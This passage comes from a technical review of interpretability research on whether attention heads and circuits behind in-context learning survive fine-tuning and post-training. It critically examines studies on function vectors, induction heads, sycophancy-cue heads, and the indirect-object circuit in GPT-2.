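where $\alpha_i$ is the last token's attention to label $i$ in the demonstrations, and a label is "right" if it is the correct answer to the query. They trained only the query and key weights, using 512 prompts per dataset, and applied the loss only to heads that already attended mostly to labels. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on eight classification datasets, with four demonstrations, rose from 66.6% to 80.2%.

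In a version with fixed values of $A$ and $B$, applying the loss to every head instead lowered the result from 80.1% to 70.4%. Some heads evidently need to attend to something other than labels, whereas He and Hu pushed every head in nine layers towards the same pattern. Cho and colleagues' method also slightly lowered accuracy on datasets not used in training, from 66.0% to 64.3% in a compressed version of the model.

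### Whether the maximised model lost in-context learning

He and Hu describe their result as a dissociation in which the attention score rises to its maximum while in-context learning fails to improve. The near-zero question-answering gap is weak support for this, because every tuned model had one. The four gaps in the table range from −0.010 to 0.035, and with 200 questions a single gap has a standard error of up to about 0.046. He and Hu never report the base model's gap, so it may already have been near zero before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these questions was only about 30% even with correct demonstrations.

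An intact model could easily have a gap this small. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the answers in demonstrations with random ones, and accuracy on multiple-choice tasks fell by only 1.7 points on average. The demonstrations still helped because they showed the model the format, the range of possible answers and the kind of text to expect. A 1.7-point effect would be hard to detect with He and Hu's test, and a gap that small is a poor measure of how much the demonstrations help overall.

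The random-label test and tests of learning a new mapping between inputs and labels measure different abilities, so one can't replace the other. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes learning a new mapping from recognising a familiar task. A model can recognise a familiar task even when the demonstrations have random answers, but it has to learn the mapping when the labels are arbitrary symbols. In the paper's experiments, even small models could recognise tasks, while the ability to learn mappings improved with model size and the number of demonstrations. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), two small models with non-standard architectures gained little from correct labels compared with random ones, yet they learned the new mapping when all the labels were consistently flipped.

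The maximised model scored highest on the test that requires learning a mapping. Its gap of 0.352 isn't reliably larger than the base model's 0.306, but it exceeds the ordinary fully trained model's 0.188 by about 3.4 standard errors. The two fine-tuning runs trained all the weights on the same instruction data and differed only in the extra term that pushed up the maximised model's attention score. That term may have protected the model's ability to learn new labels from its prompt, but a single run of each kind can't establish this. He and Hu mention the result mainly to show that their tests can still detect in-context learning. It also undercuts the idea that the maximised model had stopped learning from demonstrations.

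That leaves the fall in MMLU accuracy from 0.371 to 0.279, which is a loss of general ability if it is real. The test has 240 questions, so the drop is about 2.2 standard errors. He and Hu's main table gives no MMLU score for the base model, and 0.371 is also the maximised model's own score at step 100, so it may not be a separate measurement of the base model. When they repeated another of their training methods with three random seeds, the MMLU scores were 0.313, 0.367 and 0.429, a wider spread than the drop. The maximised model scored between 0.254 and 0.283 at every checkpoint they list from step 2,500 onwards, which makes a fluke at the final checkpoint unlikely, but those checkpoints all belong to one run.

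The timing is also evidence against a simple link between sensitivity and damage. By step 500, the attention score had already reached 1.225, while MMLU accuracy was still 0.367. If the harm is real, it came after step 500, as the score approached its ceiling and the heads lost almost all of their remaining spread.

Some of the attention figures can't all be right. In layers 12 to 20, He and Hu report a score of 1.418, which is above the mathematical maximum of 1.414. A small numerical error could explain that. The main score is harder to reconcile with the reported sharpness. A row's squared length can't exceed its largest weight, so if the largest weight averages 0.94 in both prompts, the average distance is at most

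$$\sqrt{0.94+0.94}\approx1.37$$

Even if every head were perfectly sharp on the shuffled prompts, the limit would be 1.39, not 1.413. He and Hu may have computed the two figures on different prompts or heads. The base model's average top weight of 0.18 is also surprisingly low. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* found that the first token in Llama-2-7B often receives more than half of the attention. Leaving out the first token would explain the low figure, but He and Hu don't say that they did. These problems make the exact percentages less trustworthy, but they don't affect the geometric argument, which holds for any attention rows.

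### Anchoring attention to the base model

He and Hu then tried penalising change in attention instead of rewarding it. Their AnchorTune method adds the average distance

$$\lVert a_{\text{tuned}}(D)-a_{\text{base}}(D)\rVert_2$$

to the training loss, where $D$ is a few-shot prompt with correct demonstrations and $a$ is a head's attention row at the last token. This is a better measure of survival than the sensitivity score, because it compares the tuned model directly with the base model on the same prompt. Two models can have equal sensitivity and attend to entirely different tokens. But He and Hu use the distance only as a penalty and don't report its value for the ordinary runs, so it isn't clear how far their attention patterns had moved.

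With a penalty weight of 0.05, three runs averaged an MMLU accuracy of 0.370, an attention score of 0.500 and a question-answering gap of −0.012. He and Hu say this recovers nearly all of the MMLU accuracy that the maximised model lost, but "recovers" is misleading because the anchored runs never included the term that caused the loss. Those runs should be compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, which had an MMLU accuracy of 0.375 and an attention score of 0.500 without the penalty, so there was no loss on these measures for anchoring to repair.

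What He and Hu anchored made no clear difference either. MMLU accuracy was 0.383 when they tied the model's predictions to the base model's, 0.363 when they tied all the weights, and 0.375 when they tied only the output head. They acknowledge that these results don't show that attention in particular is what needs protecting.

They also tried to keep the maximising objective but make it conditional on behaviour. They multiplied the attention score by a gate,

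$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(g-0.05)}}$$

where $g$ is how much more log-probability the model gives the right answer with correct demonstrations than with shuffled ones. When $g$ is zero, the gate is still 0.38, so the model earns more than a third of the reward for attention changes that don't help it answer. The attention score duly rose to 1.397 and MMLU accuracy fell to 0.283. The question-answering gap was 0.020, compared with −0.010 without the gate, but that difference is well within the noise.

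Ordinary full fine-tuning did clearly worse than the base model only on the random-label test, so that is the test on which anchoring could have shown a benefit, but He and Hu did not run it on the anchored models. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, tested function-vector-guided training where few-shot performance otherwise fell sharply. If an anchored Llama-2-7B kept a random-label gap near 0.306 while learning the instruction data as well as the unanchored model, that would be evidence that preserving attention patterns preserves in-context learning.

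## The same heads in base models and their released post-trained versions

In all the experiments so far, researchers chose the fine-tuning, and most of it was narrow. Companies that release open models usually publish a base model together with a post-trained version, tuned on a broad mixture of instructions, conversations and human preferences, often with reinforcement learning at the end. Comparing the two can't show which part of the training caused a change, but it tests models that people use. In the pairs that researchers have compared, few-shot accuracy didn't fall, most of the important heads remained important, and some grew stronger.

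Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, measured the accuracy of five base models and their released post-trained versions on about 50 simple tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and picking the fruit from a list. The instruction scores are zero-shot accuracy averaged over the five best instructions for each task.

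| Model | 10-shot, base | 10-shot, post-trained | Instruction, base | Instruction, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 74.0 | 80.4 | 58.2 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 65.6 | 69.3 | 54.8 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.1 | 84.6 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 72.9 | 77.4 | 82.4 | 83.6 |

Ten-shot accuracy rose after post-training in every pair, by 2.5 to 6.4 points. Llama-2-7B gained the most, and its post-trained version is the chat model that lost 19.6 points on other tasks during Jiang and colleagues' sentiment sequence. The accuracy gap He and Hu measured between correct and shuffled demonstrations grew from 62 to 67 points in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed at 53 in the 1B model. But most of these tasks are familiar, so the gains don't rule out some loss of the ability to learn arbitrary labels.

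### Function vectors from demonstrations and from instructions

Davidson and colleagues mainly asked whether a model represents a task the same way when prompted with examples as when prompted with a description. They compared heads by causal effect and the resulting vectors by accuracy.

They repeated Todd and colleagues' search with demonstrations and adapted it for instructions. In the adapted version, each prompt had an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", followed by a query. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text of similar length and probability, such as random tokens, an encyclopedia snippet or an instruction for a different task. They then built the instruction function vector from the 20 heads with the largest causal effects.

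The two searches mostly found different heads, sharing 7 of their top 20 in both versions of Llama-3.2-3B and 4 of 20 in both versions of Llama-3.1-8B. In the base models, the heads found only with instructions were, on average, several layers deeper than those found only with demonstrations. In the post-trained models, the instruction-only heads were earlier, at almost the same average depth as the demonstration-only heads. Function vectors lose much of their effect in late layers, so this earlier position may partly explain why instructions work better after post-training, although Davidson and colleagues did not test this.

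They conclude that post-training doesn't seem to adapt the demonstration heads, but their evidence is indirect. The two searches had the same number of heads in common before and after post-training, and in those shared heads, the activations from demonstrations were as similar to the activations from instructions after post-training as before. Both findings could be true even if the 20 demonstration heads differed between the two models or their outputs changed. The causal scores also suggest some change. The table gives the average gain in the probability of the right answer from patching one of the top 20 heads.

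| Heads and prompts | 3B, base | 3B, post-trained | 8B, base | 8B, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0139 | 0.0256 | 0.0136 | 0.0147 |
| Instructions | 0.0036 | 0.0072 | 0.0028 | 0.0067 |

After post-training, the instruction heads' average effect doubled in the 3B model and more than doubled in the 8B model. The demonstration heads' effect rose by 84% in the 3B model but by only 7% in the 8B model. So the demonstration heads were at least as effective after post-training, but "not adapted" describes them much better in the 8B model than in the 3B one.

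The vectors show a similar contrast. Davidson and colleagues added each vector at about a third of the model's depth, testing demonstration vectors on ten-shot prompts with shuffled answers and instruction vectors on zero-shot prompts. Demonstration vectors worked in both versions of the models, though less well in the base Llama-3.1-8B, where a third of the depth was a poor place to add them. Instruction vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, and were much more effective after post-training. In OLMo-2, whose intermediate checkpoints are public, instruction vectors became more effective after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and again after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The final reinforcement learning stage added little.

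Davidson and colleagues then added each post-trained model's instruction vector to its own base model, which amounts to activation patching between two models. In three of the five base models, accuracy rose nearly to the level that the same vector produced in the post-trained model. In the two Llama-3.2 models, the effect was minimal or slightly negative. The later layers of the three base models that improved could therefore already carry out a task when given the vector, but the models lacked a good way to derive it from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues report this test only for instruction vectors. Patching demonstration vectors in both directions would test the few-shot mechanism more directly.

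In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose output names the task. They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and read off the top ten tokens. On prompts about capitals, for example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives "cities", whether the prompt contains demonstrations or a description of the task. On average, 73% of such heads appeared for both kinds of prompt. These heads are largely different from the function-vector heads, so this result doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues.

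The base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B already had largely the same heads as the post-trained models, with a comparable causal effect, but the base models had fewer of them for most tasks. This difference may not mean that post-training created new heads. A head qualifies if it names the task on at least 10% of prompts, so one that rises from 8% to 12% would be counted as new.

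### Comparing attention patterns

These studies selected heads by their effects or the content of their output. Comparisons of attention patterns began with a related kind of head. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model a question that it could answer only by repeating that sentence. A head's retrieval score is

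$$\frac{|g_h\cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the hidden sentence and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies. A head counts as copying a token if the model is generating that token and the head attends to it, in the hidden sentence, more than to anything else. Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1. Masking the top 50 brought every model's score on the test below 50, while masking random heads did much less harm.

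Retrieval-head scores in base models correlated at more than 0.8 with those in their variants, which included Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat. Between model families, the correlation was below 0.1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining recipes, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models trained separately on the same recipe would probably show little correlation too. The more informative comparison, within families, indicates that chat tuning left most retrieval heads in place, though a correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variance unexplained.

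Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, measured induction in four pairs of base and post-trained models by computing prefix-matching scores on a string of 1,000 common tokens shown twice. They also tested copying by showing the models 500 random words and then repeating one from the middle of the list. The table gives the mean prefix-matching scores and the probability the models assigned to the word that had followed the repeated word.

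| Model | Score, base | Score, post-trained | Next word, base | Next word, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.0006 | 0.0437 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.0017 | 0.0054 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.0713 | 0.0050 |

(The probabilities for post-trained models come from runs with one random head removed, the closest to an intact model that the paper tabulates.)

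Instruction tuning changed the mean induction scores by at most 0.04, which Bajaj and colleagues call a modest effect. It changed behaviour far more, and in two models behaviour moved in the opposite direction to the score. A model's average induction score is evidently a poor guide to whether it will copy. Mistral's mean score fell slightly while the probability of the correct successor rose about seventyfold. Base Mistral mostly repeated the word it had just read, whereas the post-trained version continued the list. Gemma's mean score rose while the probability fell to a fourteenth of its earlier value.

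It is also unclear which heads these means cover. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, which is hard to reconcile with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.05 if the mean covers all heads. The mean could also stay stable if some heads' scores fell while others' rose. Bajaj and colleagues map the difference for each head and found the largest changes in Gemma's upper layers, but they don't report how many top-scoring heads the two models in each pair share.

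Their ablations provide better evidence. The model saw ten demonstrations, each a list of 14 letters followed by an exact copy, and then had to copy a new list. They measured how often the model followed a recalled letter with the correct next letter.

| Model | Intact | 50 induction heads removed | 50 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
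| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The base and post-trained versions of both models could do the task, and all four depended on the heads with high induction scores. The gap between removing these heads and removing random ones was wider in the post-trained models, but the results are noisy. In the base Llama, removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. Copying a list is also almost pure induction, so these results are weak evidence about tasks such as translation.

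### A text model adapted to speech

Speech is a harder test of the mechanism, because the new tokens are very different from text. Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied one model, SpiritLM, in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*. Its developers made it from Llama-2-7B by continuing pretraining on interleaved speech and text, which is not the usual kind of post-training. The model had to read a sentence aloud after demonstrations that paired written sentences with recordings. One demonstration clearly improved its performance.

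Pouw and colleagues ranked heads by prefix-matching score, a measure of their attention pattern, separately for text and speech tokens. They judged the heads' importance by few-shot performance after ablation. The top 50 heads for text and the top 50 for speech had 25 in common, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three on average. Many of the heads therefore match patterns in both text and speech, while others favour one.

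Zeroing all 50 speech heads or all 50 text heads caused a large drop in few-shot performance, while zeroing random heads caused a small one. Zeroing only the 25 speech-specific heads reduced performance about as much as zeroing all 50 speech heads. Zeroing the 25 text-specific heads had a smaller effect, possibly because the task requires spoken output. The experiment didn't zero the shared heads alone, so it doesn't show how much a mechanism inherited from text contributes.

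In a preliminary comparison on random tokens, Pouw and colleagues found that prefix-matching scores were generally higher in the original Llama-2-7B than in SpiritLM. Continued training on speech may therefore have weakened induction, but they say this needs checking. They don't report whether the same heads score highest in both models.

### Heads that follow a cue in the prompt

Research on why models follow wrong suggestions offers some of the best causal comparisons between base and post-trained models. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, asked multiple-choice questions and added a cue towards a wrong option. The cue could be a user's opinion ("I think the answer is B"), an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, or a few-shot demonstration that gives the same question a wrong label.

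To compare the causal effects of heads in the post-trained models, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the prompt without the cue, and counted how many changed answers returned to the correct one. Patching eight heads together reversed 92% of the changes in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Gemma-2-2B, seven heads reversed 80% of the changes caused by a stated opinion. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads, and the top eight reversed only 44%. Many of the same heads matter across cue types. Heads chosen without using the misleading demonstrations still reversed 93% of the changes those demonstrations caused in Llama and 69% in Gemma-2-9B.

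Gupta and colleagues call a head a reader if it usually attends most to the letter of the suggested option, and a writer if it mostly attends elsewhere but patching it reverses many answers. They compared attention patterns to see whether the readers existed before post-training. For each base model, they ranked the heads in a fixed band of layers by attention to the suggested letter. The highest of the three readers ranked first or second, and the top two were both in the top seven.

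They did not patch single heads in the base models, so this ranking doesn't establish that the readers had the same effect there. Attention to the letter also partly follows the answer a model is about to give. When the prompt contained no cue, readers in two other post-trained models attended most to a given letter on 22–47% of the questions where the model chose that letter, compared with 4% of those it answered correctly. Several readers have almost no effect on their own, even in the post-trained models.

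Another of their experiments did patch a group of heads in a base model, Llama-3.1-8B. This model rarely follows cues in chat format because it rarely answers correctly there to begin with. Placing eight ordinary dialogue turns or three multiple-choice examples before the question made it answer and follow cues more often. Patching three readers and three writers together, all identified in the post-trained version, then reversed 53% of the changed answers with the dialogue turns and 60% with the examples. Random sets of heads reversed at most 7%. The writers alone reversed 48% and 54%, and the readers alone 2% and 3%. The base model therefore already contained working heads of this kind, but most of the demonstrated effect came from the writers, not from the heads whose attention Gupta and colleagues had ranked.

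Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, provide the missing single-head test for Llama-3.1-8B. They studied early heads, which carry a user's stated opinion to the last token, and later heads, which retrieve the answer. When they patched every head in the base and post-trained versions, 7 of the top 10 early heads and 9 of the top 10 later heads were the same in both. Head effects in the two versions correlated at 0.68 and 0.96, respectively. The early heads' effect more than doubled after post-training.

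The overlap of seven in ten between the base and post-trained models is only slightly lower than the overlap between two tasks in the same model. When Chen and colleagues kept the post-trained model fixed and switched from multiple-choice questions to open-ended trivia, 8 of the top 10 early heads were the same. The overlap between models also fits the slow turnover of causal heads that Jiang and colleagues saw during sequential tuning. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) likewise reports, from a smaller experiment in which the researchers did the tuning themselves, that seven or eight of a base model's top eight heads for following the context remained on the list. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, only one of the eight was among the model's top ten induction heads.

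### What changes if the heads stay the same

Part of the apparent change comes from the prompt format. Gupta and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions that both versions answered correctly without a cue. In chat format, the base model followed the cue 0% of the time and the post-trained model 48%. In plain text, the base model followed it 75% of the time and the post-trained model 58%. The two formats therefore support opposite conclusions about which version follows the cue more often, and a study that tests only one can mistake a model's unfamiliarity with the format for a missing mechanism.

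To test whether the remaining difference lies in the heads themselves, Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3-8B, another post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, at its supervised fine-tuning stage. The model followed the cue on 80% of the test questions before the change and on 81–82% after it. Copying the key and value weights as well made no real difference. The rest of the model kept its tuned weights, so post-training may have changed the inputs to these heads or what later layers do with their output.

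Gupta and colleagues found such a change at the last stage of training, between DPO and the final reinforcement learning checkpoint, when cues came to have a stronger effect on the answer in 12 of 13 comparisons. For both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they then ran each of these two checkpoints with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers, just below the readers. For suggested answers, this moved the cue's effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Tulu-3 failed the first control test because random sets of layers that included its main writer moved the effect about as far. In a second round that avoided the circuit's layers, no random set moved it by as much as 30%.

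Swapping only the queries moved the effect 54–57% of the way in OLMo-2. In Tulu-3, swapping the queries, keys or values separately moved it 33–50% of the way. A change in where heads attend can therefore explain much of this shift in OLMo-2, but in Tulu-3 the information they read appears to have changed as well.

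## Circuits for tracking objects and names before and after fine-tuning

The claim that fine-tuning preserves and strengthens a model's existing mechanisms predates most of these comparisons of released models. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, identified a circuit (a set of components that together produce one behaviour) in the original Llama-7B and ran it in three fine-tuned versions. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, extended the work to a circuit in GPT-2 small and to training on wrong answers. In both papers, the original heads still produced most of the behaviour after ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a circuit can survive fine-tuning when it is useful for the training task, but weaker evidence about few-shot learning, which usually gets worse when demonstrations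 aren't useful for that task.

### Finding which object is in which box

Each prompt in Prakash and colleagues' test lists the contents of seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". The objects and letters are random, so the model can't answer from knowledge stored in its weights, and guessing among the seven objects gives 14% accuracy. The prompt contains the facts to look up but no demonstrations of the task.

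The list names the object before the box, while the question names the box first. In the list, a comma or full stop follows "F", so literal induction would raise the probability of punctuation. If both used the same order, an induction head could match the earlier "Box F contains the" and copy "apple".

Llama-7B answered 66% of 500 prompts correctly. Vicuna-7B, a version tuned on user conversations, scored 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both tuned on synthetic arithmetic, scored 82%, although their training data contained no boxes. Goat's developers used LoRA, while Prakash and colleagues trained all the weights on the same data to make FLoat.

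To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the answer with path patching, which replaces the signal between two chosen components and leaves their other connections unchanged. After they removed heads that contributed less than 1%, 72 heads remained, in four groups.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The box's letter in the list | Attend to the words in their own clause |
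| Position detectors | 20 | The box's letter in the question | Work out where in the list the object is |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token | Bring that position to the end of the prompt |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token | Attend to the object at that position and copy it |

Some heads act at more than one token, so the 72 entries are 67 different heads.

Patching supports most of these descriptions. Suppose researchers replace a head's output with its output from another prompt, whose question is about the third box. If the model then names the third object in the original prompt's list, the head was carrying a position. If it names the object from the other prompt, the head was carrying the object itself. All 40 value fetchers carried the object, while 14 of the 20 detectors and 5 of the 7 transmitters carried the position. The structure readers showed neither effect,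 and their description is based on where they attend.

Position only partly explains how models look up objects. In variants of the test where only irrelevant text or punctuation differed, patching the transmitters produced the predicted object just 34–38% of the time. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied the same kind of look-up in nine instruction-tuned models. With 20 groups of items in the prompt, position decided the answer for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. The models also found the answer through the word paired with it, or through a direct pointer to the answer. Fine-tuning could therefore change how much a model relies on each method, and a test for position alone might miss that change. The paper did not compare tuned models with their base versions.

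### Running one model's circuit in another

Prakash and colleagues tested each circuit on its own by keeping its heads and mean-ablating all the others. They define faithfulness as the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's. They ran the base model's circuit in all four models, then did the same with circuits they found separately in Goat and FLoat. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Full model | Llama's circuit (72 heads) | Goat's circuit (175 heads) | FLoat's circuit (175 heads) |
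|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 81 | 76 |
| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 79 | 82 |

Llama's circuit had a faithfulness of 97% in Vicuna, 89% in Goat and 88% in FLoat, while random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. In Goat, Llama's circuit alone scored 73%, more than the full Llama-7B model. So the base model's heads still worked together after fine-tuning, and they worked better after arithmetic training.

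The claim that fine-tuning added heads is less well supported. Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues had to choose how many candidates to start with. They used 90 in Llama but 200 in each arithmetic model, and much of the difference between 72 and 175 heads could come from that choice.

Goat's circuit also worked in the untuned Llama-7B, where it scored 77%, so this larger set of heads could evidently do the task before any arithmetic training. It did better than the full model, which suggests that some of the other heads were interfering. If so, tuning may have helped partly by suppressing those heads. The averages that replaced the other heads might also have helped by steering the model towards naming an object. FLoat's circuit raised Llama's accuracy by only 3 points, so the effect depends on which heads remain.

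The tuned models also did not keep the whole circuit. Prakash and colleagues describe the new circuits as approximate supersets of the old one, but each lacks a quarter of it, keeping 54 of its 72 entries and only 27 of its 40 value fetchers. The overlap is still far greater than chance, since a random set of 68 heads would include about three of the 40 value fetchers. Some of the missing heads may have been redundant, because the tuned models seem to have more backups. Removing the 40 value fetchers from Llama left it with 19% accuracy, while removing the 68 value fetchers in each tuned model's circuit left Goat with 41% and FLoat with 51%.

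### Patching activations from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues then asked which step of the circuit had improved. Ordinary activation patching compares two prompts in one model. Their method, cross-model activation patching, compares two models on one prompt:

1. Run the tuned model on the prompt and save the outputs of one group of heads.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt and replace the outputs of the same heads, at the same tokens, with the saved ones.
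3. Let the base model's remaining layers finish, and check the answer.

In notation close to that of *Weight Patching* (2026), which sets out the method formally, the patched run is

$$M_{\text{base}}\bigl(x;\; z_c := z_c(x\mid M_{\text{tuned}})\bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $z_c$ the output of component $c$. Because the prompt is the same, any change in the answer comes from the difference between the two models' weights.

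Patching the outputs of the tuned models' value fetchers into Llama-7B raised its accuracy from 66% to roughly the tuned models' 82%. Patching in the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially, though by less. Tuning had therefore left these outputs in a form that the base model's later layers could use directly.

The full recovery doesn't show that the value fetchers themselves improved. Their output already contains the object that the tuned model has looked up, so patching it into the base model would raise accuracy in the same way even if all the improvement had happened in earlier layers. The transmitters' result is more informative, because Llama's own value fetchers still had to use the better position signal to find the object.

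Replacing whole outputs also doesn't show which parts of them have changed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched only parts of a tuned model's activations into its base model at layer 18. Patching the coordinates in planes with a periodic structure, the most recognisable structure in the activations, raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Patching along the main directions in which the two models' activations differed raised it to 73.0%, and 16 such directions, a small part of the activation, were enough to recover 91–94% of the tuned model's performance.

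Neither kind of patching shows which weights changed, because an activation depends on all the computation before it. Gupta and colleagues copied base-model weights for six heads into a post-trained model, and the post-trained model's behaviour hardly changed.

### Finding the right name

Chhabra and colleagues chose a circuit that contains induction heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, and the model prefers it to the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes and works roughly as follows:

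1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads, using marks left by previous-token heads, attend to "went", the word after it. Both write information about the position of the first "John".
2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) read this information and steer the next group away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

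The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of "Mary", and backup name movers, which take over if the ordinary ones fail. When the researchers removed all the ordinary name movers, performance fell by only 5%.

The induction heads in this circuit pass on the position of the repeated name, whereas a literal induction head would promote "went", the word that followed the name earlier. Changing the position information in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position did less than 8% as much. A prefix-matching score would identify these heads as induction heads without showing what the circuit uses them for.

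The main measure is the logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". It averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of "Mary". The 26 heads alone produce 87% of this difference.

### Training on correct and corrupted sentences

Chhabra and colleagues tuned GPT-2 small on 6,360 such sentences with the correct endings. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes over the data and 26.83 after 100. Since the model had almost always picked the right name already, the training mainly made it more confident.

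The search for the circuit was repeated at each stage. After three passes, adding the newly found heads to the original circuit changed its logit difference by 2.2 out of 11.50. After 100 passes, adding new heads changed it by only 0.41 out of 26.65, so nearly all the later growth came from the original heads. One name mover attended less to "John" and wrote more strongly. A backup head began to act as a name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers, which work against the correct answer, also grew stronger.

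Chhabra and colleagues also patched only the attention patterns from the tuned model into the original, leaving the original values in place. The heads in the circuit then performed their functions better, so some of the improvement came from changes in which tokens they attended to. In Lee and colleagues' linear model, attention patterns are the part at risk in few-shot learning.

They next corrupted the training sentences in three ways:

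- **A random name at the end.** "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca" became "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie", although Stephanie appeared nowhere else in the sentence. After three passes, "Mary" still came first in a test sentence, but its score was 21.70 compared with 21.40 for "Elizabeth", who wasn't in the sentence either. The name movers had lost their ability to copy. Chhabra and colleagues traced this back to the S-inhibition heads, which now steered them away from both names.
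- **The subject's name at the end.** "Mark gave flowers to Mark" taught the model the opposite rule. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −11.06 after five passes. The name movers now promoted the subject, the negative name movers suppressed it, and removing the S-inhibition heads made no significant difference.
- **A new name in place of the second subject.** In "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca", no subject is repeated. This training caused no significant change in the mechanism.

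Chhabra and colleagues conclude that the damage was local. When they patched the corrupted model's attention patterns into the original, the heads with the largest effects were mostly members of the circuit. But they measured these effects by the logit difference on the same kind of sentence, so they would have missed a head that had stopped working only for other tasks, such as translation or few-shot classification. The result shows that the wrong answers came mainly from altered parts of the old circuit, but it doesn't rule out damage elsewhere.

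In at least one case, fine-tuning changed a feed-forward block as well as attention heads. Chhabra and colleagues also studied GPT-2's circuit for choosing a later year, as in "The war lasted from the year 1713 to the year 17". After three passes of fine-tuning on sentences that ended with an earlier year, the model gave earlier years 97 percentage points more probability than later ones. Most of the attention heads were no longer in the circuit, and an important feed-forward block had switched from favouring later years to favouring earlier ones.

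### Whether the mechanism returns

Chhabra and colleagues then retrained the corrupted models on correct sentences. The models regained the ability to pick the right name within three to five passes, depending on the corruption. The main name mover they examined copied the indirect object again, more strongly than it had originally. The circuits they found after retraining resembled the original, with some added heads, and accounted for 95–96% of the models' performance. In the test with years, the preference for later years returned to 94 percentage points, close to the 95 reached after tuning on correct data alone.

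The return of the same heads suggests that the corruption left much of the original structure in place. It would also be expected after so little training. With ten sentences per batch, three passes amount to about 1,900 small updates at a low learning rate, so the weights may never have moved far from those that supported the old circuit. Without a comparison with a model that never had the circuit, we can't tell from the speed of recovery whether the model still had the old mechanism or learned it again.

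Chhabra and colleagues gave their models thousands of examples of the task they were testing. Recovery without such examples, like that of the counting ability in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, would be stronger evidence of survival.

### How much the same heads can hide

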